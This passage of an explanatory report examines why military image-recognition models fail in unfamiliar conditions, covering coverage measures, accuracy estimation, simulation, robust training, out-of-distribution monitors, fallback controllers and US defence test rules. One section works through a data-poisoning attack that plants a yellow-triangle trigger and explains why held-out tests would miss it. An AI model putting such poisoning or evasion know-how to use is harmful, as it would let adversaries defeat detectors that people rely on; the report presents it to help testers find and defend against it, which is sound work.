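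Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted this idea to compare machine learning datasets. Suppose the army records three conditions for each picture: sand or snow, day or dusk, and overhead or side view. Its training set contains four of the eight combinations: sand by day from overhead, sand by day from the side, sand at dusk from overhead, and snow by day from overhead.

| Conditions | Pairs in the training set | Missing pair |
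|---|---|---|
| Ground and light | sand–day, sand–dusk, snow–day | snow–dusk |
| Ground and view | sand–overhead, sand–side, snow–overhead | snow–side |
| Light and view | day–overhead, day–side, dusk–overhead | dusk–side |

The set has only 9 of the 12 pairs of conditions, a combinatorial coverage of 75%. A simple checklist would not show the gaps, because each condition appears somewhere in the set.

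Coverage of every conceivable pair is often less important than coverage of the pairs that occur in the field. Let T be the set of pairs in the field pictures and S the set in the training pictures. Set-difference coverage is then

share of new pairs = (number of pairs in T but not in S) / (number of pairs in T)

If the field pictures show snow at dusk from overhead and snow by day from the side, they contain six pairs. One third of these, snow–dusk and snow–side, are new to the model. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* suggests using such gaps to warn that a model may not transfer well and to choose which pictures to collect next.

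In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They recorded four features of each picture: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that a second network had learned from the upright digits. A picture counted as "not covered" if any pair of its feature values never occurred together in a training picture.

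| Rotation | Accuracy, all pictures | Covered pictures | Pictures not covered | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on the pictures that were not covered. This is evidence against earlier critics' claim that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. Testers can use the measure to find hard pictures before they run the model. Some of the uncovered pictures may be badly written digits that anyone would find hard to read, particularly at 15°, where only 161 of the 10,000 were not covered.

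Coverage is much weaker as a guarantee. At 45° the network got fewer than half of the covered pictures right, even though all their pairs of features had occurred in training. The share of new pairs, in the last column, barely changes while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%, so nobody could have used it to predict how badly the network would do.

Cody and colleagues instead emphasise the reverse measure, the share of training pairs that are absent from the rotated pictures, which rises from 4% to 28% as accuracy falls. But this share would also be high for a unit that used its detector only over sand at noon, conditions that make up a small and familiar part of the training data.

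The choice of features largely determines the result. When Cody and colleagues left out the map region, the only one of the four features that depended much on rotation, they found no correlation between coverage and error. Someone who did not know that rotation mattered might have left out the same feature and concluded that the training set was complete. Two of the other features depend on the digit itself, so testers need labels to calculate them.

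Coverage helps testers decide which scenes to include, but not how many pictures of each they need. Eight scenes could cover all 760 pairs in the earlier example, but ruling out a 1% failure rate in each would still take 299 pictures per scene, or 2,392 in total. The plan would also miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. Kuhn and colleagues stress that accidents often involve several conditions at once, and give the example of a camera that did not recognise a white truck.

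### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drone over the snow collects thousands of pictures a day, but labelling each one takes an analyst's time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled pictures.

If only the mix of conditions has changed, the old test results may be enough. Suppose a labelled test of the vehicle-naming model contained 1,900 desert pictures and 100 snowy ones, and unlabelled pictures from the unit show that half its work is now in snow. Testers can give each snowy picture ten times its old weight (0.50/0.05) and each desert picture about half (0.50/0.95). This gives the correct error rate for the new mix, about 37.5%. But the estimate depends mainly on the 100 snowy pictures, so its margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. If the old test had contained no snowy pictures, reweighting could not have corrected the estimate.

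A related calculation works for label shift. The desert detector flags 97% of pictures with a military vehicle and 5% of the rest. Suppose it flags 592 of 10,000 new pictures, and let s be the unknown share with a vehicle. Then

0.97s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.0592

which gives s = 1%, the true figure for the quiet stretch of desert in the first section. From this share, the army could work out without a single new label that only 16% of the alarms are right.

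The same calculation fails badly if the pictures within each class have changed. Suppose snow raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, while 1% of pictures still contain a vehicle. The detector then flags about 20.8% of the pictures, and the equation gives s = 17%. The army would wrongly conclude that vehicles had become common, because the calculation doesn't account for the detector's higher false alarm rate.

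Other methods use the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues proposed one in 2022 that starts with labelled test pictures from the original source. If the detector gets 96% of these right, testers choose a threshold that its confidence exceeds on 96% of them. If its confidence exceeds the same threshold on 70% of unlabelled field pictures, they estimate that it gets 70% of the field pictures right.

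This works if the detector's confidence falls about as fast as its accuracy. For the Air Force's missile program, an accuracy estimate that took confidence at face value would have been far too high. A threshold corrects for constant overconfidence, but not for overconfidence that appears only with the new sensor.

No method that uses only unlabelled pictures can estimate accuracy correctly under every shift. Suppose the surplus trucks appear in 20% of the new pictures. The detector is right to flag them if they belong to the army and wrong if they belong to the road-repair firm. The pictures and the detector's answers are identical in both cases, so any calculation from them must give the same estimate, although the true accuracies differ by 20 points. Every such method therefore relies on an assumption about how the labels relate to the pictures, which the unlabelled pictures cannot confirm.

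Labelling a few field pictures is often a better use of an analyst's time than testing on more desert pictures, which would not reveal a failure in snow however many were used. If the detector gets 61% right in the snow, it will make about 12 errors on 30 pictures, which take about an hour to label. A detector that was still 96% accurate would make six or more errors on 30 pictures only about once in a thousand tries, so 12 errors would be strong evidence that accuracy had fallen.

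Validating a model takes far more labels than rejecting one. If the model made no errors on the 30 pictures, the army could rule out only error rates above about 10%, since a model with a 10% error rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The army would need thousands of independent pictures taken in snow to support a claim of one error in a thousand.

Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, include such a comparison in a method they developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. An independent team inspects the training and test data, compares them with samples from the place where the system will work and, where it can, retrains and tests the model. The team is independent partly so that its members can report bad results without harming their careers. The team may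 use substitute data if the real data are unavailable, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that changes in an environment are difficult to predict. The comparison is therefore most useful when the deployment site is known and someone can collect pictures there beforehand.

### Simulated snow

If testers cannot reach snow before the deployment, they can simulate it. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends simulation for dangerous or complex situations and for searching thousands of scenarios for rare failures. Simulation can also supply labels without extra work, because the program that draws the tank can record its position.

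The weakness of a simulated test is similar to that of a test with the wrong mix. Let e_sim be the detector's error rate on simulated snow and b the difference between its error rates on real and simulated snow. Then

real error = e_sim + b

A million simulated pictures can make the estimate of e_sim almost exact, but they provide no information about b.

A simulated test can make a system look worse or better than it is in the field. In the speech results described earlier, Deep Speech 2 made about twice as many errors in simulated noise as in real noise, but people's errors rose even more steeply, so the simulated recordings were probably just harder. A test on those recordings alone would have made the system look worse than it was in real noise. A detector tested on simulated snow without glare might look better than it was.

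Learned models make b especially hard to predict. The Department explains that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the field only if those data share the relevant correlations with real data, and that usually nobody knows beforehand which correlations the model will use. A detector might, for example, rely on the slightly sharper edges of simulated tanks. The guidebook suggests comparing the main patterns of variation in the real and synthetic images, and checking whether the model performs differently on the two. A large difference in the patterns is a reason to distrust the simulation, but the detector may still treat the two sets differently when the patterns are similar.

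Testers can estimate b by photographing real scenes and simulating the same ones. With 100 real pictures and no simulation, they could estimate a 39% error rate to within about ten points. Suppose they simulate those 100 scenes with the same vehicles, light and viewing angle, and the detector is right on both versions or wrong on both in 95 of them. Matching the scenes removes much of the chance variation, so they can estimate b to within about four points. They can then simulate thousands of further scenes of the same kind and correct the simulated error rate by b. Simulation makes the 100 real pictures more informative, but testers still need them.

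The correction may not hold for conditions that none of the 100 scenes included. The Department warns in a footnote that the available methods cannot validate a simulation where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Many of the conditions testers most want to simulate, such as a blizzard or an enemy's new decoys, fit that description.

Greater realism helps but is expensive. The most faithful simulation of a whole system would run the system's actual software in real time on realistic sensor inputs, and anything less could miss important failures. To run one, the government needs to own the rights to the software and keep experts who can work with it. The guidebook suggests building several simulations of increasing fidelity and using the more faithful ones to check the less faithful ones. Each simulation would also need its own verification, validation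 and accreditation.

A simulation is more dependable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the detector misses simulated tanks whenever snow covers their tracks, testers can cover a real tank's tracks with snow and photograph the tank. If the detector misses that one too, the weakness is real, however crude the simulation was.

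## Can better training or monitoring make up for brittleness?

An army that finds a weakness in its detector can train the detector differently, so that it fails in fewer new conditions. The army can also add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a person or a simpler machine.

### Wider data and artificial variety

The most direct remedy for failure in snow is to train on pictures of snow. Even some training pictures from the new conditions can help a great deal, as they did for the satellite networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) make a similar point in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* about research that trains networks on photographs and tests them on cartoons. In practice, they write, it would be easiest to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. But this remedy only works for conditions that someone can foresee and photograph.

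Engineers who cannot get new pictures can alter the ones they have, a technique called data augmentation. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) puts each training picture through three chains of random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its range of colours. It then blends the three results with random weights and mixes in the original. Training also penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and its altered versions. On ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially damaged pictures, this cut the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. Its error on clean pictures also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

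Hendrycks and colleagues had left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's types of damage. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) argues that this precaution may not be enough. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture, for example, looks much like motion blur, so a network can learn to handle blur without training on it. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new types of damage and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that both collections were about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates for three ways of training a ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of each picture.

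| Training | ImageNet-C | New types of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

On the new types of image damage, AugMix's gain shrinks from 8.9 points to 5.3, and Patch Gaussian's from 8.8 to 1.1. This damage still leaves the scene unchanged, so the 5.3-point gain does not show that AugMix would help when the terrain changes from sand to snow.

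In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues also found that a network's error on a type of noise stayed low unless almost none of its training pictures contained that noise. Engineers can therefore mix many kinds of alteration and use each one rarely. The Waterbirds network, by contrast, learned little from its 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. One likely reason is that augmentation alters pictures of every class, so the network cannot treat the altered ones as a few exceptions to memorise.

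### Adversarial training

To resist deliberate alterations, engineers can train the network on them. For each picture x with label y, a program searches for the most harmful alteration δ within a size limit b, and training then minimises

average over pictures of max_{|δ| ≤ b} penalty(f(x + δ), y)

A faint pattern that an attacker can reverse no longer lowers this penalty, so the network learns to rely less on it. But the network also becomes less accurate on unaltered pictures, as did the networks trained for the proofs described earlier.

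Hendrycks and colleagues found that, averaged over four network designs on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on clean pictures from 5.4% to 17.3% and lowered the error on damaged pictures only from 29.0% to 27.2%. The gap between the two shrank from 23.6 points to 9.9, but mostly because the networks did worse on clean pictures. Adversarial training also halved how often the networks changed their answer between nearly identical frames, from 4.3% of steps to 2.2%. It therefore helps most with brittleness in the Department's narrow sense. It tends to make training about ten times slower.

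The protection covers only alterations of the kind and size the program searched for. A camouflage net exceeds any such size limit, and Lohn observes that these defences often fail when attackers change their methods.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can favour a model with a serious weakness. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example in which one model is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while another is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%.

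Group-robust training instead minimises

max_g (average penalty in group g)

by giving more weight during training to whichever groups have the largest errors. It would pick the first model. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 6.7% to 86.0%, and average accuracy fell by less than a point, from 93.8% to 93.2%.

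That is a large gain against a known shortcut, but it requires someone to name the groups and label the training pictures by group. Each group must also contain some pictures, so the army cannot make snow a group if it has no pictures of snow.

### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for training on several domains so that a model works in one it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training, which pools the images from the training domains. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, hiding one domain at a time and giving every method the same networks and number of tuning attempts. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The best of the eight, which matches the statistics of the network's internal features across domains, averaged 67.2%, and group-robust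 training averaged 65.5%.

Part of the difficulty is choosing a method's settings without pictures from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them. One artificial collection contains handwritten digits whose colours relate to the labels differently in each domain, so colour is a shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, scored 51.8% on this collection, against 52.0% for ordinary training. When the researchers chose the settings using labelled pictures from the hidden domain, it scored 70.2% against 58.5%. The method could weaken the shortcut, but only with labels that an army would not have before deployment.

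Ordinary training has also improved since 2020. *ERM++* (2023) tuned it more carefully and reported better results than the earlier baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of pooled training a persistent puzzle, and proves that pooled training is not the best choice in one setting that corresponds to concept shift. For the surplus trucks, a model that also uses information about the region can do better, but someone must first know that the label differs by region.

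Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the largest recent comparison of models that combine several sensors. They concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements, but their results are more mixed. The best method gained one point in recognising the sentiment of video clips. The gain was large enough for a maintenance unit to notice in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%.

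An engineer cannot tell in advance which method will give such a gain. The method that ranked first at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound ranked last on the motors, slightly below ordinary training. Even the best method diagnosed only 51.1% of cases correctly under the hardest operating condition, compared with 99.8% for a network trained on that condition.

### Pretraining and averaging

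Recent methods usually start from a pretrained model, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from the pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of pretraining from that of the methods for an open version of CLIP, a model whose robustness comes mainly from its training data. They measured how closely the model matched each test picture to its correct caption before any further training, and used a threshold on that match to split the pictures into those the model had already learned well and those it had not.

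| Further training | Learned well | Learned poorly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary, with parameters averaged | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| Best specialised result | 84.7% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary further training lowered the model's accuracy by eight points on the pictures it had already learned well. Several of the specialised methods keep the model close to its starting point, so part of their advantage is that they preserve more of what it learned in pretraining. On the poorly learned pictures, the best result is ten points above ordinary training but far below training on the target domain. Accuracy is lower on these pictures partly because they are harder, since even in the last row of the table it is 15 points lower than on the well-learned ones. The shortfall was worst for photographs from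 automatic wildlife cameras, where the best method got 24.9% of the poorly learned pictures right, against 83.2% with training on the target domain. An army's overhead infrared images may be a similar case.

The method in the third row of the table is related to an ensemble but needs less computation. An ensemble averages the answers of several networks, much as the three detectors described earlier voted, and it suits underspecified models because their weaknesses vary with the random seed. Teterwak and colleagues instead averaged the parameters of one network over the later part of its training. This adds no computation when the network is used, and it gained six points on the poorly learned pictures. Ensembles also help with confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ensembles made more mistakes as pictures became more damaged, but their calibration stayed nearly steady. Neither voting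 nor either kind of averaging removes a shared shortcut.

On this evidence, the 2020 finding needs some revision. Specialised methods now outperform ordinary training more clearly, especially when they start from a pretrained model. However, no method is reliably better, and all of them still perform well below training on examples from the place where the model will be used.

### How a monitor scores inputs

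An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector monitors for unfamiliar inputs by scoring each input and flagging those that score below a threshold. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend using one alongside a model's confidence estimates, because those estimates are unreliable on unusual inputs.

The simplest score is the model's own top confidence, which requires no extra computation. But Hein and colleagues found that models were overconfident on unfamiliar pictures, which makes the score less reliable on such pictures.

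Another kind of score uses distance. The last layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers z, its features. If the training pictures of a class have average features μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, the distance of a new picture from that class is given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the monitor flags pictures that are far from every class. This can catch inputs that the model classifies confidently. However, the features come from the network under suspicion. If the desert detector has learned to look only at whether the ground is churned, a tank on fresh snow may have nearly the same features as an empty stretch of smooth sand.

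A density score avoids this by using a separately trained model of p(x), the probability of the picture itself. But a picture can have a high density and still look nothing like the training data. Suppose each of a picture's 150,000 pixel values independently followed a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The most probable picture would be plain grey, but practically no training picture would look like that.

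To evaluate a monitor, researchers test it on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and often report the AUC, the chance that it scores a random familiar input higher than a random unfamiliar one (ties count half). If three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which makes monitors easy to compare but makes the AUC a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will face. It also measures performance only on the unfamiliar inputs that the researchers chose.

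### When detection can be learned

That dependence on the chosen inputs raises the question of whether any monitor could work for all of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this question mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given only familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the data grow. The same procedure must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

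If those combinations are unrestricted, no procedure can succeed, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. The best treatment of a picture in the overlap depends on how often each source produces it, and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar source. Even if overlap is forbidden, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet that condition, but the theorem guarantees success only in the limit of unlimited data.

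Fang and colleagues also prove more encouraging results under narrower assumptions. For example, detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection works better in practice than the theory suggests. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from case to case instead of being fixed for all. However, an army would still not know how much data its own case required.

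The theory also does not cover the army's main problem. Fang and colleagues define unfamiliar data as inputs from classes absent from training. A new type of vehicle might qualify, but a tank in the snow does not, because tanks were already a class in the detector's training data.

### What a monitor achieves

Suppose the army's model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. It gets 3% of the familiar inputs wrong and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. That is 27 errors plus 60, so 8.7% of its answers are wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones.

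| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and sent to a person | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Left to the model | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Errors among those left | 25.65 | 12 | 37.65 |

A person has to look at only 125 of the 1,000 inputs, and the error rate among the remaining 875 is 4.3%, about half of what it was.

This assumes that flags and errors are independent within each group. They may not be, because the monitor misses unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones by its measure, and the model may be especially likely to get those wrong. If it got all 20 wrong, the remaining error rate would be 5.2%.

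The mix of inputs matters more. After a move north, 900 of the 1,000 inputs might be unfamiliar. The same monitor then flags 725 inputs, and the model is wrong on 40% of the 275 left unflagged. The monitor no longer makes the model usable, but because flags rise from 125 to 725 per 1,000 inputs, the commander can tell within a few dozen pictures that conditions have changed. Watching the flag rate is one way to do the drift detection that US defence rules require. It would not detect the surplus trucks, because they look exactly like the army's.

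Lohn objects that detection helps only if the system can do something safe next. A driver-assistance system can hand control to an alert driver, but a car without a steering wheel has to decide whether to swerve, however strange the scene. He sees the same difficulty in military systems that have lost communications, and perhaps in cyber defences that act too fast for a person to intervene. He accepts that a camera system that detects that its output may be wrong could leave the decision to radar or another sensor, but this is only a partial remedy because the overall system then relies on fewer parts.

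The objection is right, but how much it matters depends on what happens if the system does nothing. A detector that cues analysts can skip a doubtful image with little harm. An attack drone that has lost contact can often hold its fire, but for a system that defends a ship against incoming missiles, holding fire may be more dangerous than firing by mistake.

### A simpler controller as the fallback

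Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The simple controller monitors the learned one and takes over before the system reaches a dangerous state. American F-16 fighters have a related system, which briefly takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

Engineers could apply the same idea to the unmanned truck described earlier, which drives at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. They would add a radar that takes ten readings a second, each at most 1 metre above the true distance, and a short program that brakes whenever the radar reads 12 metres or less. When an obstacle is 11 metres away or less, the radar reads 12 metres or less, so the program brakes no later than the first reading taken at that range. The truck moves 1 metre between readings, so the obstacle is still at least 10 metres away at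 that reading. The camera network could then make an error of any size without causing a collision.

The engineers still have to test the radar's 1-metre limit in snow, but this is a far narrower task than validating the camera network. The radar also makes the truck stop more often, since it may react to harmless objects, and an enemy could halt a convoy with a cheap metal reflector. A stationary truck may also be unsafe under fire.

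This kind of fallback suits hazards that a simple sensor can detect by measuring something like distance or altitude. No short program can tell whether the detector has mistaken a tractor for a tank, and a program that could would make the detector unnecessary.

### A person as the fallback

A person can make that judgement, given enough time. If a monitor checks ten pictures a second and flags one in eight, people must review 1.25 pictures a second. If each takes five seconds, reviewing them would keep more than six analysts continuously busy.

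People also tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those with only their instruments. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Simulated flying differs from checking photographs, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but an analyst could plausibly make both kinds of error, particularly when a program like the Air Force's missile detector reports 90% confidence.

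A monitor can make the first kind worse. Suppose that before the army installed one, an analyst checked all 1,000 pictures and caught two thirds of the 87 errors, leaving 29. With the monitor, she checks only the 125 flagged pictures, gets every one right, and trusts the rest. This saves her a great deal of work but leaves about 38 errors. Sending her a random sample of unflagged pictures as well would show how often the model is wrong on them.

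Better training reduces brittleness to changes that engineers can photograph, simulate or specify in advance, such as blur, faint alterations and a known link between birds and backgrounds. Monitoring doesn't make the model less brittle, but it identifies some of the inputs on which the model is likely to fail. This prevents harm only if a person or a simpler controller can take over in time. Neither approach deals well with new scenes that the model represents as similar to its training data, or with an enemy who learns which scenes have this effect.

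## What do defence rules require, and are they followed?

American defence rules call for tests on unfamiliar inputs and for monitoring once a model is in service. The most detailed are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued in December 2024. The manual covers operational testing and live fire testing, in which testers check how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. If the army with the desert detector were American and bought its software through the Department of Defense's acquisition system, its testers would have to follow the manual.

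### Four datasets

In the manual, the Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset. For the desert detector they would look like this:

| Dataset | Pictures | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16,000 from the desert | Fitting the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | 2,000 from the same desert | Tuning the model | Developers and testers |
| Test | 2,000 more, possibly from the same desert | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers |
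| Independent test | New pictures, some from unfamiliar conditions | Judging performance in operations | Testers only |

The engineers already had the first three sets. The fourth, an independent set, is the manual's main measure against brittleness, because a held-out test cannot show how a model performs outside its training distribution. Testers build the independent set from existing military scenarios, such as those used in defence planning. It must include both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples and allow for erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. The programme manager and the test agency jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

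The independent set must not share any instance with the other three. Consecutive video frames count as different instances, so the rule still allows nearly identical frames in the independent set and another set. Testers who want real independence have to separate the data by flight, place or date.

A bigger weakness is that the manual doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, a maximum acceptable drop in accuracy, or the share of unfamiliar pictures in the independent set. Suppose the detector gets 96% right over sand and 61% over snow. If a tenth of the independent set shows snow, the overall score is 92.5%. If half does, it is 78.5%. A detector that needs 90% to pass would therefore fail only on the second set, even though both sets contain familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

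The lack of a set figure is understandable, since one manual has to cover everything from maintenance software to missile defence and no single figure would suit them all. Testers must also develop a rationale for the system's performance across its full operational space, which would be hard to do honestly with one average. But a programme under pressure has much freedom to choose how demanding its own test will be.

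Programme managers must also get the test agency access to the developer's training data and the model's technical details. This lets testers check what counts as "unfamiliar" for a particular model. It works well if the contractor trained the detector from scratch, but if the contractor started from a pretrained vision model, some of the training data may be web pictures that the contractor has never seen and has no right to hand over.

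### Which tests are adequate?

The manual leaves each test agency to define an adequate test, but the Department of Defense gives two examples of how to measure adequacy. One is how far the test data differ from the training data. The other is how well the test data match the operating environment, including whether the same combinations of features occur in both.

Testers need both measures. Suppose an army whose model was trained on desert scenes is about to move to a forest. A test set of snow scenes would do well on the first measure because it is very different from the training data, but it would have none of the combinations of shade, foliage and angle that the army will meet. Testers could detect this gap with the second measure, but only if someone knows what the forest looks like from a drone.

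The second measure is similar to the combinatorial coverage described in the section on testing and has the same limits. A good adequacy score therefore shows that the testers chose relevant pictures, but they still have to run the model.

Several smaller provisions deal with faults described in earlier sections. Testers must allow for the same training data producing different models on different runs, which is the root of underspecification. They must consider the effects of compressing a model to fit another computer, since the version on the drone may not behave exactly like the one that passed on a server. They must also evaluate how well operators can predict the system's behaviour, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Predictability matters a lot for a brittle model, because an operator who knows that the detector is poor over snow can stop relying on it there.

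### Deception and poisoned data

Live fire tests under the manual must include attacks on the AI itself. The Department of Defense lists evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction, along with "counter-AI techniques" in general. Evasion means deceiving a system in use, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. Interrogation means querying a system to learn about it. (Security researchers normally use "extraction" for stealing a model or its data, though the manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information from data with AI, which is hardly an attack.)

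Data poisoning happens earlier, while the developers are still collecting data. Suppose an enemy slips 200 doctored pictures into the army's 20,000 before the engineers split the data. Each shows a military vehicle with a small yellow triangle on its side and is labelled "no military vehicle". About 160 of them land in the training set, and the detector learns to associate a yellow triangle with that label. The enemy then paints yellow triangles on its tanks so that the detector will miss them.

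A poisoned detector of this kind has a shortcut that somebody planted, and the held-out test would not reveal it. About 20 of the 2,000 held-out pictures are doctored and carry the same false label, so a detector that has learned the shortcut scores about one percentage point higher than one that has not. The independent set would probably not reveal it either, because pictures collected separately contain no yellow triangles.

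Testers therefore need other ways to look for poisoned data. They can trace where the pictures came from. The manual helps by requiring data cards, which are short documents that record a dataset's sources and how people collected and labelled it. Testers can also search for small patterns that change the model's answer. Neither method guarantees that they will find the triangle.

### After fielding

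The Department of Defense manual requires testing to continue after a system enters use. Test organisations must enable the "timely detection of data drift" and support monitoring of the fielded system, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. Reasons to measure performance again include new sensors, new data feeds and changes in the threat.

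The programme chooses the criteria, and they are of little use if no one can tell when they have been met. A unit in the field can't apply "retest if accuracy falls below 90%" unless an analyst labels some pictures, because it doesn't otherwise know its detector's accuracy. "Retest if the monitor flags more than a quarter of the day's pictures" is better because the unit can check it without labels. In the previous section's example, a move north raised the share of flagged inputs from 12.5% to 72.5%, which would meet this criterion on the first day. The criterion would still miss the road-repair firm's surplus trucks, which resemble the training data too closely for the monitor to flag them. A rule such as "retest before moving to a new region" would cover some of those cases without any statistics.

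Test plans must also state when and how often developers retrain each model, and identify the regression tests that each round of retraining requires. These tests check that a new version can still do what the old one did. Contractors who retrain a model overnight, as Maven's did in 2022, can comply only if most of those tests run automatically. The manual tells testers to automate as much as they can.

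### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the Department of Defense regards it as the most mature area for these tests. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a series of choices towards a goal. The Department intends to add both when test procedures mature.

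The reason for the exclusion is clear from the four datasets. A picture of a tank has a correct label, so testers can score the detector's answer against it. Reinforcement learning generally has no label for each choice. Whether a drone's controller was right to turn left depends on what happens next, which may include an enemy's reaction to the turn. A long answer from a language model can also contain both correct and incorrect sentences.

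Still, the kinds of AI that the manual excludes are now among the most important. They include the language models that the Department has connected to Maven Smart System and many learned controllers for drones. Broader operational testing rules still apply to systems built on them, but the manual gives their testers no AI-specific procedures. The most detailed American test rules therefore don't cover the faults that recent language models still have, such as answering a question that rests on a false premise.

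The manual also leaves room for exceptions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve deviations for the programmes that his office oversees.

### Guidance, weapons and the British approach

In its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include sensitivity to small changes in the input and the complicated way a model's output depends on its training data. Frequent changes to the system make testing harder still. It is therefore difficult to judge a system from particular tests, which an official must do before approving a purchase.

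The guidebook suggests bringing testers in early, adding mathematical proof to physical tests, and making sure that requirements can be tested. It also suggests that testers help shape the concept of employment, the plan for how a unit will use the system. This is perhaps its most practical suggestion for a brittle model, because if early tests show that the detector fails over snow, limiting it to the desert may be quicker and cheaper than making it work everywhere.

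But test guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional, as *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) points out. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO recommends involving testers early, and found that binding policies largely omit this and similar practices for the two kinds of programme that account for most weapons spending. A programme can therefore ignore some of the guidebook's best advice without breaking a rule.

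DoD Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, sets further rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, and new tests if machine learning changes how the weapon operates. These tests are well suited to finding brittleness. However, a detector that only directs analysts to interesting photographs is not an autonomous weapon, so it would not normally get the senior review, even if officers later choose targets from what it found.

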